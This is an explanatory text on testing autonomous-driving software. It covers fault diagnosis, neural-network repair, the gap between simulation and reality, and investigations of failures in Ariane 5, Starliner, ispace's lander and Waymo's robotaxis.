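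Kim and colleagues used Apollo's internal messages to group their 520 hazardous behaviours into 156 cases and then 15 causes. One cause makes the car stop at a stop sign and never move again, which is all an observer would see. To make the car stop, Apollo places an imaginary wall at the sign, and only its stop-sign program can remove the wall. In the failed runs, the car could not change lanes and planned a new route just after its front had crossed the stop line. Apollo then classified the car as no longer at a stop sign and switched to another program, which left the wall in place.

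According to the guidebook, cognitive instrumentation is expensive to build and can produce too much data to analyse. Recording also takes processor time, so it can change the timing of the fault that engineers are trying to find. An outside tester with black-box access usually cannot record internal signals or replace a module's output.

Once engineers think they know the cause of a failure, they can test their explanation on similar scenes. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) generates them from a known failure by changing conditions such as the route, the other road users, puddles or the weather. The software may pass in a new scene, or fail for a different reason. For example, if the car slides into the pedestrian because the road is wet, that failure provides little evidence about the five-frame rule.

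### Repairing a neural network

Now suppose the confirmation rule is correct, but the detector gives a half-hidden pedestrian a score of 0.41 when the threshold is 0.5. The engineers can reproduce this every time and trace it to the detector, but there may be no faulty line of code. The network calculates scores by performing the same millions of multiplications on every image, so no particular line deals with pedestrians behind vans.

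Code coverage doesn't help much either. *SafePlanner* ran 84% of the functions and 63% of the decisions in the parts of Apollo's planner that it measured, and the gaps showed, for example, that the car never crept forward before a right turn. But a typical detector runs almost all of its code on a single image, so coverage is nearly complete after one test.

Some methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. Shaw and colleagues describe one based on *Shapley values*, which come from a way of dividing a reward fairly among a team. It might show that the edge of the van lowered the pedestrian's score, but it would not show which weights to change. The engineers could lower the threshold to 0.4, but the car might then brake for shadows and posters.

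More often, a team adds pictures of half-hidden pedestrians to the training data and retrains the network. Retraining can change every weight, including those the network uses to recognise cyclists or traffic lights. In the miniature car that Irfan and colleagues tested, for example, retraining replaced one failure at the stop sign with another. Shaw and colleagues warn of a similar problem in automated program repair, where a patch can fit the failed tests so closely that it causes new faults elsewhere.

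The total number of failures can hide such changes. Suppose a team runs both builds on the same 10,000 scenarios:

| | New build passes | New build fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old build passes | 9,972 | 8 |
| Old build fails | 16 | 4 |

The number of failures falls from 20 to 12, but the new build fails in eight scenarios that the old one handled correctly. The team should rerun these eight to rule out flaky results, then examine each one. One might involve a child in the road, while most of the repaired failures might be harmless stops.

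If the team trained on the scenario that revealed the fault, that scenario is a weak test of the repair, because the network may have learned that particular street. The team can create variants of it, train on some and keep the rest for testing. The 0.1% bound applies only to the old build, so to claim it for the new one, the team needs another 3,000 passes in random scenarios that it did not use to train or choose the new weights.

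## Whether results in simulation carry over to the real world

A developer can rely on a simulated test result only if the same test on a real street would end the same way. The simulation has missed a failure if the simulated car stops for a pedestrian the real car would hit, and it has raised a false alarm in the opposite case.

Suppose a team could run 1,000 scenarios both in simulation and in reality, with these results:

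| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Passes in simulation | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 57% of the alarms (60 of 105) are real, so almost half of the failures engineers investigate would not happen on the road. Of the 895 passes, 40 (4.5%) miss a real failure.

Summary figures can make this simulator look better than it is. Its pass/fail results match the real ones in 91.5% of scenarios, but a simulator that passed every scenario would match in 90%. The simulated failure rate of 10.5% is also close to the real rate of 10%, although the simulator found only 60 of the 100 real failures.

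The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the software fails. Suppose a better build fails in only 10 of the 1,000 scenarios, and the simulator still catches 60% of real failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other scenarios. It then produces six correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 11% of its alarms are correct. Passes become more reliable, since only 0.4% of them miss a real failure.

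A stricter oracle can reduce missed failures but cause more false alarms. In the pedestrian scene, the team could require the simulated car to stop at least 1 m short of the pedestrian. That would allow for a real car that travels up to 1 m further than the simulated one, but it would also fail the correct build, which stops 0.5 m short. In their 2026 review of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues consider stricter criteria reasonable where missed failures are the more serious error, but say developers should also report the extra false alarms.

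### A pedestrian dummy on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated and real tests of a scene much like the pedestrian example. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses in front of it and hesitates partway. The team ran version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo software in a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and in a simulator with a detailed copy of part of the site. On the track, a motorised platform moved a pedestrian dummy.

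The experiment had three stages:

1. The team simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of the runs.
2. They chose seven versions for the track: two unsafe ones, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were clearly safe.
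3. They ran each version two to five times on the track, for a total of 23 runs.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that were unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Versions that were safe in simulation | 1 run | 14 runs |

Safe results in simulation carried over to the track more often than unsafe ones. Versions that were safe in simulation were safe in 93% of their track runs, while those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 62.5% of theirs. In one of those unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy.

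The second figure is very rough because it comes from only eight runs. Its 95% confidence interval would stretch from 24% to 91% even if the runs were independent, and they were repeats of just two versions. The figure also depends on the exact limit. In one of the five unsafe runs the car came 6 cm too close, so with a limit of 2.4 m only four of the eight would have been unsafe. The 93% is not an estimate for the whole scenario either, because the team deliberately included two versions far from any failure.

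The track results varied a lot. In five runs of one version, the car's closest approach to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. This was partly because a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so it did not always set off at the intended moment.

To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues reconstructed four of the track runs from the recordings and simulated each one five times. They compared the car's paths using a measure that averages the differences along the whole drive, so two paths 1 m apart everywhere would score 1. The real and simulated paths scored between 0.9 and 1.4. The repeated simulations differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4, so random variation in the simulation explains only a small part of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately.

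Apollo's internal data suggested a cause for each of the six unsafe track runs. In four, the planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before impact. These causes come from the track data, so the simulated car may have failed for different reasons even where the simulation and track verdicts matched.

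Such experiments are small because they take so much work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half a day to do about 25 runs.

### The same small car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, investigated which parts of a simulation lead to wrong verdicts. They used a Donkey Car, an open-source model car, on indoor tracks with obstacles, and compared four settings:

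- *SIL*: the car and its sensor data are both simulated.
- *ViL*: the real car moves, but the software receives simulated sensor data.
- *Mixed reality*: the real car moves, and the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added.
- *Reality*: the car, the obstacles and the sensor data are all real.

They tested two programs. One is an end-to-end network trained on real camera images, and the other is a modular program that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. In the easy scene, the obstacles stand on straight sections. In the hard scene, one stands on a bend and another just after it. A third scene is in a different room, where the network had not been trained. The table gives the number of runs in which the car failed by hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane.

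| Scene and program | SIL | ViL | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

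SIL both raised false alarms and missed real failures. In the hard scene, it raised a false alarm in every run of the end-to-end program and missed all the failures of the modular one. In the new room, it missed all the failures of the end-to-end program. The false alarms partly offset the missed failures in the totals, so SIL had five failures in 29 runs and reality had seven. Mixed reality had the same number of failures as reality in every row.

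The simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one with the same throttle commands, and its left turns had a 45% smaller radius. ViL almost eliminated these errors by using the real car, but the end-to-end program still failed all five runs in the hard scene. The simulated images are therefore a more likely cause of those false alarms than the simulated motion.

For the modular program, Lambertenghi and colleagues repeated the hard scene but gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The program then passed all eight runs in SIL and all eight in reality. Its real-world failures had come from detecting the obstacles, which was easier with the simulated sensor.

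The experiment has only three to eight runs per setting, and a model car on a smooth floor avoids many of the problems of a full-size car. All four settings ran the driving software on the same workstation, so the experiment did not test for timing faults on an onboard computer. Mixed reality is also possible with full-size vehicles. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes changing a real truck's lidar and camera data while the truck drives on a test track, so that the software responds to virtual traffic.

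### What Waabi's realism score measures

Waabi also compares its simulator with real drives. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, explains how the company, which she founded, does this:

1. It rebuilds a recorded drive in the simulator, including the other road users, the weather and the light.
2. It runs the same software release in the simulated scene, in closed loop, typically for tens of seconds.
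3. It compares the truck's simulated path with its real path and calculates a score.

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports that its simulator averages 99.7% realism. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company claims the simulation is accurate enough to prove its trucks safe without driving them for miles on real roads.

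Urtasun makes a good case for comparing individual drives instead of overall statistics. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and in reality, but for different reasons. In simulation it might detect pedestrians who are not there, while in reality it might mistake scraps of tyre for obstacles. The statistics would match even though the simulation would not reproduce the software's real faults.

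However, a simulation can score high and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose the score is 100% minus the distance between the real and simulated paths as a percentage of the drive's length, and the pedestrian scene includes a 200 m approach. The real car stops 0.5 m short of the pedestrian. The simulated car brakes 40 ms later, travels 0.6 m further and hits the pedestrian. The two cars are never more than 0.6 m apart, which is 0.3% of 200 m, so the score is at least 99.7% even though the real car passes the test and the simulated car fails.

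Urtasun does not give the number of scenarios or say how often the simulated and real verdicts agreed. Her five examples, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%, are ordinary motorway manoeuvres such as changing lanes for merging traffic and taking an exit. They suggest the simulator reproduces normal driving closely. To find out how many failures the simulator misses, Waabi would also need paired drives in which the real truck failed or came close to failing.

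### Whether more realistic images make verdicts more accurate

The small-car experiment provides some evidence that they do. ViL and mixed reality both used the real car, so they differed mainly in the sensor data, and only mixed reality matched the real results. On a common measure of image similarity, where identical images score 1, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 and the mixed ones 0.93. A network trained on real images can easily make mistakes on images that differ this much from its training data. The new room may have caused the opposite error, because its real background confused the network and the simulated one did not.

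But the experiment compared simple computer graphics with mostly real images, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by improving an already good renderer. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that better images may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can change the test result when the car is close to its braking limit. In the pedestrian scene, the correct build would fail in a photorealistic simulator that delivers its images 50 ms late, but could pass in a plainer one with accurate timing.

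Lambertenghi and colleagues note that simulated and real images can produce different signals inside a network even when they look alike. Urtasun defines realism by whether the software drives in simulation as it would on the road, rather than by how the simulation looks, because a simulation is meant to predict how the system will perform in reality.

Whether results carry over also depends on the type of sensor. The small car's modular program used depth data instead of camera images, and it passed every run in the new room. Apollo also detected obstacles with lidar in the GoMentum experiment, so sharper textures on the simulated buildings would probably not have changed the results.

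More realistic images therefore help when they restore a detail that affects what the software detects. A team can check this by rendering the same paired scenarios with the old and new renderers and counting the wrong verdicts from each. Suppose the new renderer reduces the false alarms in the 1,000 scenarios from 45 to 20, but the simulation still misses 40 real failures. The engineers waste less time on false alarms, but 4.3% of the scenarios that pass in simulation still fail in the real world, hardly less than before.

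### When two simulators disagree

The same software can produce different test results in two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened with driver-assistance systems, and in which the simulators also differed from reality. The openpilot network described earlier failed more than half of its scenes in AlpaSim, but in HUGSIM it often stalled and so avoided collisions. The simulators' different scenes and scoring rules may explain part of this difference, but an engineer using only AlpaSim would look for a different fault than one using only HUGSIM.

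If two simulators give different results for the same scenario, at least one is wrong, though a team may need a real test to find out which. The team can still combine the results. Suppose a second simulator is as accurate as the one used for the 1,000 scenarios, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real failures found | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Passes that hide a failure |
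|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first simulator reports a failure | 60 | 45 | 57% | 4.5% |
| Either simulator reports a failure | 84 | 88 | 49% | 1.9% |
| Both simulators report a failure | 36 | 2 | 95% | 6.7% |

Engineers with little time to investigate can start with the failures that occur in both simulators. A team that wants to rely on a passing result should require the test to pass in both.

The gains from testing in a second simulator depend on the two simulators' errors being independent. If both use the same faulty brake model, for example, they will often miss the same failures. The *digital siblings* method combines predictions from several simulators, and *MultiSim* searches for failures across simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that the benefits reported so far do not establish that simulators match reality when they agree with each other.

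### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 peer-reviewed studies of the reality gap in driving systems, selected from 4,195 publications. Of the 235 studies, 179 propose a way to reduce the gap, and 56 only measure it.

The review sorts most measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measurements from at least two of these families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. This makes it hard to tell which differences matter. For example, a study that measures only how closely simulated images resemble real ones does not show whether the car brakes at the same moment in both settings. Only 26 studies report collision rates, and eight report how often the software passed its tests or had to be switched off.

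Even a study that measures images, braking and collisions may not establish that the images caused a wrong verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine from their data how many studies had traced a particular difference through to a verdict. To trace a difference this way, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. In the pedestrian scene, they could delay the simulated images by 20 ms and then by 40 ms. If only the second delay made the car hit the pedestrian, they would know that a 40 ms error changes the verdict in this scene, and could check whether their simulator's timing is accurate enough.

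Seven of the studies examine localization, which is how the car estimates its position, but none treats it as the main source of the gap. Many simulations give the software the car's true position, but on a real street the estimate might be wrong by two metres. A car that stopped correctly at a stop line in simulation would then stop two metres beyond it on the street.

Other researchers cannot easily check the results, because 80% of the studies report no public code, data or other test material. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore call for shared collections of paired simulated and real runs, with a full table of passes and failures. They also want results for routine scenarios kept separate from those for scenarios near the limit. In the small-car experiment, results agreed perfectly across all four settings in the easy scene, so a collection of mostly easy scenes would make almost any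 simulator look accurate.

The review covers research published in English since 2018 and leaves out industrial reports such as Waabi's. Companies may have linked more differences between simulation and the real world to test verdicts than the published research suggests.

### What limits confidence inside companies

The interviews in *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, provide a view from inside the industry. The researchers spoke to nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries and identified 13 problems that limit their testing or their confidence in its results. They sorted these into four groups:

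- *Scenarios*: teams don't know when they have covered enough situations, and situations that a program generates may never occur on a road.
- *Simulation and deployment*: the simulated world differs from the real one, and the software can change on its way to the car.
- *Running tests*: systems crash during tests, some failures cannot be reproduced, and logs are hard to retrieve.
- *Decisions*: nobody has a generally accepted answer to how safe is safe enough.

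The practitioners considered some simulators suitable for testing planning but not perception, where shadows, reflections and surface materials matter. Some of them were hopeful about Gaussian splatting but said it still has trouble reproducing reflections and materials that deform.

Better simulation would not solve several of the other problems. One practitioner said that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and shrink it for the vehicle's computer, as some of the INT8 networks described earlier did. Another described critical failures that happen occasionally and don't recur when engineers repeat the test under the same conditions. Such a failure is hard to classify because, if the simulated car passes, the simulation may be missing the fault, or the fault may not have occurred in that run.

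Limited access to data can also prevent a paired comparison. Test vehicles often drive in other countries, and restrictions on moving data across borders can make it hard to get complete logs. Without complete logs, engineers cannot rebuild the real drive accurately.

The practitioners had ways to address some of these problems, such as adding scenarios from recorded drives and repeating the simulated tests after converting a network. They knew of no general way to handle failures that cannot be reproduced or to decide how safe is safe enough. Some said that engineering experience, deadlines and budgets also influence when testing stops.

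Nine interviews cannot show how common these problems are, particularly since the researchers already had contact with seven of the participants. The researchers also relied on the participants' descriptions and did not inspect the companies' tests.

### Combining a few real tests with many simulated ones

An imperfect simulator can still help a team estimate how often the real car fails. Lambertenghi and colleagues mention *Sim2Val*, a method based on *control variates*, a standard statistical technique for correcting a small sample with information from a large one. In its basic form, the technique works like this:

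1. The team draws scenarios at random and runs each of them both in reality and in simulation.
2. It runs many more scenarios in simulation only.
3. It uses the extra simulations to check whether the paired scenarios were unusually easy or hard, and corrects the real failure rate accordingly.

corrected rate = real rate + b × (simulated rate in all runs − simulated rate in the paired runs)

The factor b depends on how closely the simulated and real verdicts are related, and is about 0.53 for the simulator in the 1,000 scenarios. Suppose that in 100 paired tests the real car fails eight times and the simulated car seven times, while the failure rate over all the simulated runs is 10.5%. The paired scenarios were apparently a little easier than average, so the corrected failure rate for the real car is 8% + 0.53 × (10.5% − 7%), or about 9.9%.

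With unlimited simulation, the number of real tests needed for a given precision falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the simulated and real verdicts. In the 1,000 scenarios, the correlation is 0.54, so the team needs 71 paired tests to match the precision of 100 real tests alone. This 29% reduction is modest, even though the simulator agrees with reality 91.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, 19 paired tests would be enough.

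The team has to choose the real scenarios at random for this purpose, so it cannot use runs like those at GoMentum, which were chosen because they were likely to produce failures. It also has to measure the correlation again after retraining a network, because the new version may respond to different flaws in the simulator.

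## Failures that simulated testing did not catch

Thousands of simulated tests can miss a fault that appears on the first flight or within weeks of release. Published investigations often contain enough detail to work out why. The table gives three broad explanations, each with a different remedy.

| Why the tests missed the failure | Example from the pedestrian scene | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test set-up could not produce it. | The simulator supplies a list of confirmed objects, so the software never uses the faulty five-frame setting. | Put the missing part in the loop. |
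| The set-up could produce it, but nobody ran the right scenario. | Every simulated pedestrian appears at least 30 m ahead. | Run more varied scenarios. |
| A run produced it, but the oracle or an engineer accepted it. | The car hits the pedestrian in one run of ten, and the team reruns the test until it passes. | Judge the results more strictly. |

The three spacecraft below ran conventional programs whose rules engineers wrote by hand. A team testing a learned controller can make the same mistakes in designing its tests as the teams that tested these spacecraft, though we can't learn anything about neural networks from the faults themselves.

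### Ariane 5: the real units left out of the loop

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 30 seconds after lift-off. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the fault was in the software of two identical inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. The failure developed in four steps:

1. A routine that aligns the units before launch kept running after lift-off. Ariane 4 had needed this feature, but Ariane 5 did not.
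2. The routine tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number was too large.
3. The backup unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

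Before the launch, engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the complete flight with much of the real equipment connected. But they replaced both inertial units with models that supplied simulated measurements without running the units' own software, so no simulated trajectory could trigger the fault.

The original plan was to connect the real units and feed them simulated sensor signals. The project dropped it in 1992 for four reasons:

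- The units should already have passed all the necessary tests on their own.
- The electronics that generated the test signals were not precise enough to check the accuracy of the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate failures of a unit only with a model of it.
- The units worked in steps of 1 ms and the simulator in steps of 6 ms, which made the connection more complex and could reduce precision further.

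The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. It preferred a less precise simulation with the real units to a precise one without them, because engineers could check guidance accuracy by other means. It also found that the units' own tests had never included Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification, so the supplier was not required to test against it.

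An earlier analysis had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. The programmers protected only four of them, partly to limit the load on the processor. They believed the other three could never get too large, but for the variable that later caused the failure, nobody had checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory.

After the accident, investigators ran what was essentially a SIL test. They ran the units' software on a computer with the trajectory recorded during the flight, and it failed in the same way. The rocket had flown normally until the units shut down, so running the real software on the planned trajectory would probably have revealed the fault before launch. The board recommended switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and running complete closed-loop simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as possible. Its report appeared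 six weeks after the accident, so it does not cover how engineers checked the repair.

### Starliner: a test that ended too soon and a wrong emulator

Boeing's Starliner capsule, built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, made its first orbital flight in December 2019 without a crew. It missed an engine firing, used too much fuel and could not reach the station. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, programme manager John Mulholland describes two software errors that ground tests had not caught.

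Starliner missed the engine firing because its clock was set wrong. It should have read the mission time from its Atlas 5 rocket during the final countdown, but it did so hours earlier. After separation, the software calculated that the time for the firing had passed many hours before, so it skipped it.

Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which operates the rocket, had simulated the launch together, but their simulations ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the engine firing due about half an hour after lift-off. Mulholland said that running the test "a number of minutes longer" would have revealed the error. Boeing had divided the mission into segments because a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours.

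The error occurred before lift-off, so the clock was probably already wrong in the joint simulations. If so, a check comparing the capsule's clock with the rocket's would have caught it without a longer run. A separate test of the next segment would have missed the error if engineers started it with the clock set correctly. Any test that begins partway through a mission can miss earlier faults in this way, because it needs starting values and the correct ones can hide the fault.

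The other error was in the controller for the thrusters on the service module, the part of the spacecraft that the capsule discards before re-entry. The controller needs one list of thrusters and valves before the module separates and another afterward. Boeing had loaded only the first. During the qualification test, the real controller was in New Mexico for engine firings, so the engineers used an emulator. The emulator's list was also wrong, and the test did not reveal the problem.

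The discarded module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield. In Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software*, Paul Hill of NASA's safety panel says the result could have been "catastrophic spacecraft failure". The clock error led engineers to review the rest of the code while Starliner was still in orbit. The real controller was back in the laboratory by then, so they could repeat the separation sequence on it. They found the wrong list and sent a correction to the spacecraft before re-entry, and the module and capsule separated safely.

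Running the joint simulation for longer could have revealed the missed engine firing, but no length of testing with the emulator could have revealed the missing thruster list.

A joint review by NASA and Boeing led to 61 actions to address the two errors. According to NASA, these included end-to-end tests with emulators similar enough to the flight system to reveal faults. The final list had 80 recommendations, 21 of which concerned testing and simulation (Via Satellite, 2020). Boeing's engineers validated the simulators and emulators before using them to check the repaired software, according to ExecutiveGov. Boeing also planned to simulate the entire next flight with flight hardware and the final software.

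### ispace: a new landing site

On 26 April 2023, a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace slowed to its planned touchdown speed of less than 1 m/s while it was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell to the ground.

ispace (2023) attributes the crash to a filter in the software that estimates altitude. The filter rejects a sensor reading if it differs too much from the current estimate, which protects the lander from a faulty sensor. On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground falls away by about 3 km. The measured altitude rose sharply, and the software rejected the correct reading as a sensor fault.

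The filter could then keep rejecting correct readings. For example, if it allows a difference of 1 km and the estimate is 10 km, it rejects a correct reading of 13 km. Without a correction, the estimate stays about 3 km too low, so the filter rejects the next reading too. Engineers had to combine a working sensor with a steep cliff to find this fault, because a test with a broken sensor over flat ground would show the filter working well.

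ispace had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021. Jatan, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports a later date from the company's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, who said it chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch. The company had tested extensively for the earlier site, which was on a plain.

According to Jatan, the simulations used real terrain data, so they could probably have included the crater rim. Most likely, nobody simulated enough of the new route. But ispace says only that its simulations "did not adequately incorporate the lunar environment", which could also mean that the simulated terrain was too smooth.

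Changing the destination can make earlier test results unreliable even if the code stays the same. A robotaxi company faces a similar problem when it expands from a flat city to a hilly one.

ispace based its findings on flight data and did not report whether it had reproduced the failure in simulation. It said it would change the software and simulate a wider range of landing conditions for its next two missions, but it gave no test results for the repair.

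### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Robotaxi software relies heavily on neural networks. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 of its driverless taxis because some had stopped or slowed for a school bus and then driven on too early.

Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The software was designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on to clear the way. The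 report does not specify whether the new prediction method was a neural network.

Most of Waymo's cars received the release in mid-September. In the first known case, which Waymo's monitoring recorded on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations for such incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

The recall report does not explain why tests before the release missed the problem, and all three explanations are possible:

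- The simulated buses may have behaved in ways that never led the software to predict that the car was blocking them.
- Waymo may have run too few scenes with school buses. In January 2026, its chief safety officer said its cars encountered thousands of school buses each week. At 2,000 a week, 12 citations in seven weeks would be about one in 1,200 encounters. A team would need about 3,500 random school-bus scenes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare. The true rate could be much higher, since not every violation leads to a citation.
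- The oracle may have passed the runs. None of the real incidents caused a collision, so a test that checked only for collisions would have passed every one.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to describe every test and simulation related to this behaviour, including the criteria and findings. A full answer would show which explanation is right.

Waymo installed a repair between 5 and 17 November 2025, after what the recall report calls "successful validation". The report does not describe the validation or mention whether Waymo reproduced the incidents in simulation.

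Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 23 incidents by late January 2026 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the repair. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, 2026, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

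The later incidents may have had other causes, so they do not prove that the repair failed. In one case, on 12 January 2026, a car stopped for a school bus in Austin and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes this sequence but does not determine the probable cause.

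A simulation in which the remote assistant always answers correctly could not produce that incident. The assistant is part of the system, so the tests should also include wrong, late and missing answers. The team then has to decide what the car should do if its cameras show flashing lights and the assistant reports that there are none.

Waymo may also have needed more data on school buses. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, safety researcher Koopman quotes the company as saying it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data could improve both the detector and the simulated buses. Koopman objects that Waymo continued to expose schoolchildren to avoidable danger while it worked on the problem.

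### Roadworks and floodwater

Waymo's recalls in 2026 show how hard it is to test for every combination of hazards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

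Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The priority problem resembles the school-bus fault, because each time the software pursued a sensible goal in the wrong situation. It cleared the way for a bus when it should have stayed where it was, and it avoided a hazard on the freeway when it should have kept out of the closed lane. The software could pass every simulated test that had only one hazard and still have this kind of fault. To find it, a team needs scenes in which two goals conflict, such as an obstacle in the car's lane next to a lane closed for roadworks.

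The repair changed the software's priorities, improved how it recognises roadworks and made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed how it prepares for planned closures and expanded its remote assistance. It began installing the new software on 16 June 2026 and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The recall report does not state whether Waymo had simulated such scenes before, whether it reproduced the incidents afterwards or how it tested the repair.

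Another recall concerned an empty Waymo car that approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at a lower speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software would therefore have passed a test that checked only whether it detected floodwater.

It is unclear from the recall report whether Waymo saw cars slow down and continue in simulated floods and considered this acceptable, or never ran such a test. Waymo's world model can generate a flooded street, but a realistic image is not enough to determine how deep the water is or whether the car would lose control in it. The simulator also needs the shape of the road under the water and a model of how the car moves through it.

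As an interim repair, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing the final repair when it filed the report in May. This kind of restriction is easier to check than a new driving decision, because engineers can test whether the car stays off a listed road, but it doesn't protect the car on a road that floods unexpectedly.

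### Reconstructing a failure afterwards

After an accident, engineers know far more about what to simulate. If a scene has ten conditions, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance and the wetness of the road, and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations. With a recording of the accident, the team may be able to identify the right combination and reproduce the failure in a single run. Before the accident, they would have had to search for it, perhaps without knowing that one of the conditions mattered.

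Even a successful reconstruction may not identify the cause. Several faults can lead to similar collisions, so engineers who adjust the simulation until the car hits the pedestrian may pick the wrong fault. They need to check their explanation against the software's internal recordings. The Ariane investigators had strong evidence because they also recovered the failed units, read out their memories and checked the code.

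Companies also use reconstructions to estimate what would have happened with a different driver. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026), the child came from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

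That comparison depends heavily on the driver's assumed reaction time. If the car and the human driver both brake at 7.5 m/s², as in the pedestrian example, the human braking about 0.3 seconds later accounts for the difference between 6 and 14 mph. The comparison also depends on the car's speed at the start of the reconstruction. With the same braking, a car that approached at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped just before the point of impact. A careful driver might have approached more slowly because children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars were nearby. Blad reports that NHTSA's investigation covers how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether it keeps to speed limits. Waymo's comparison cannot settle that question because it starts after the car's speed is already set.

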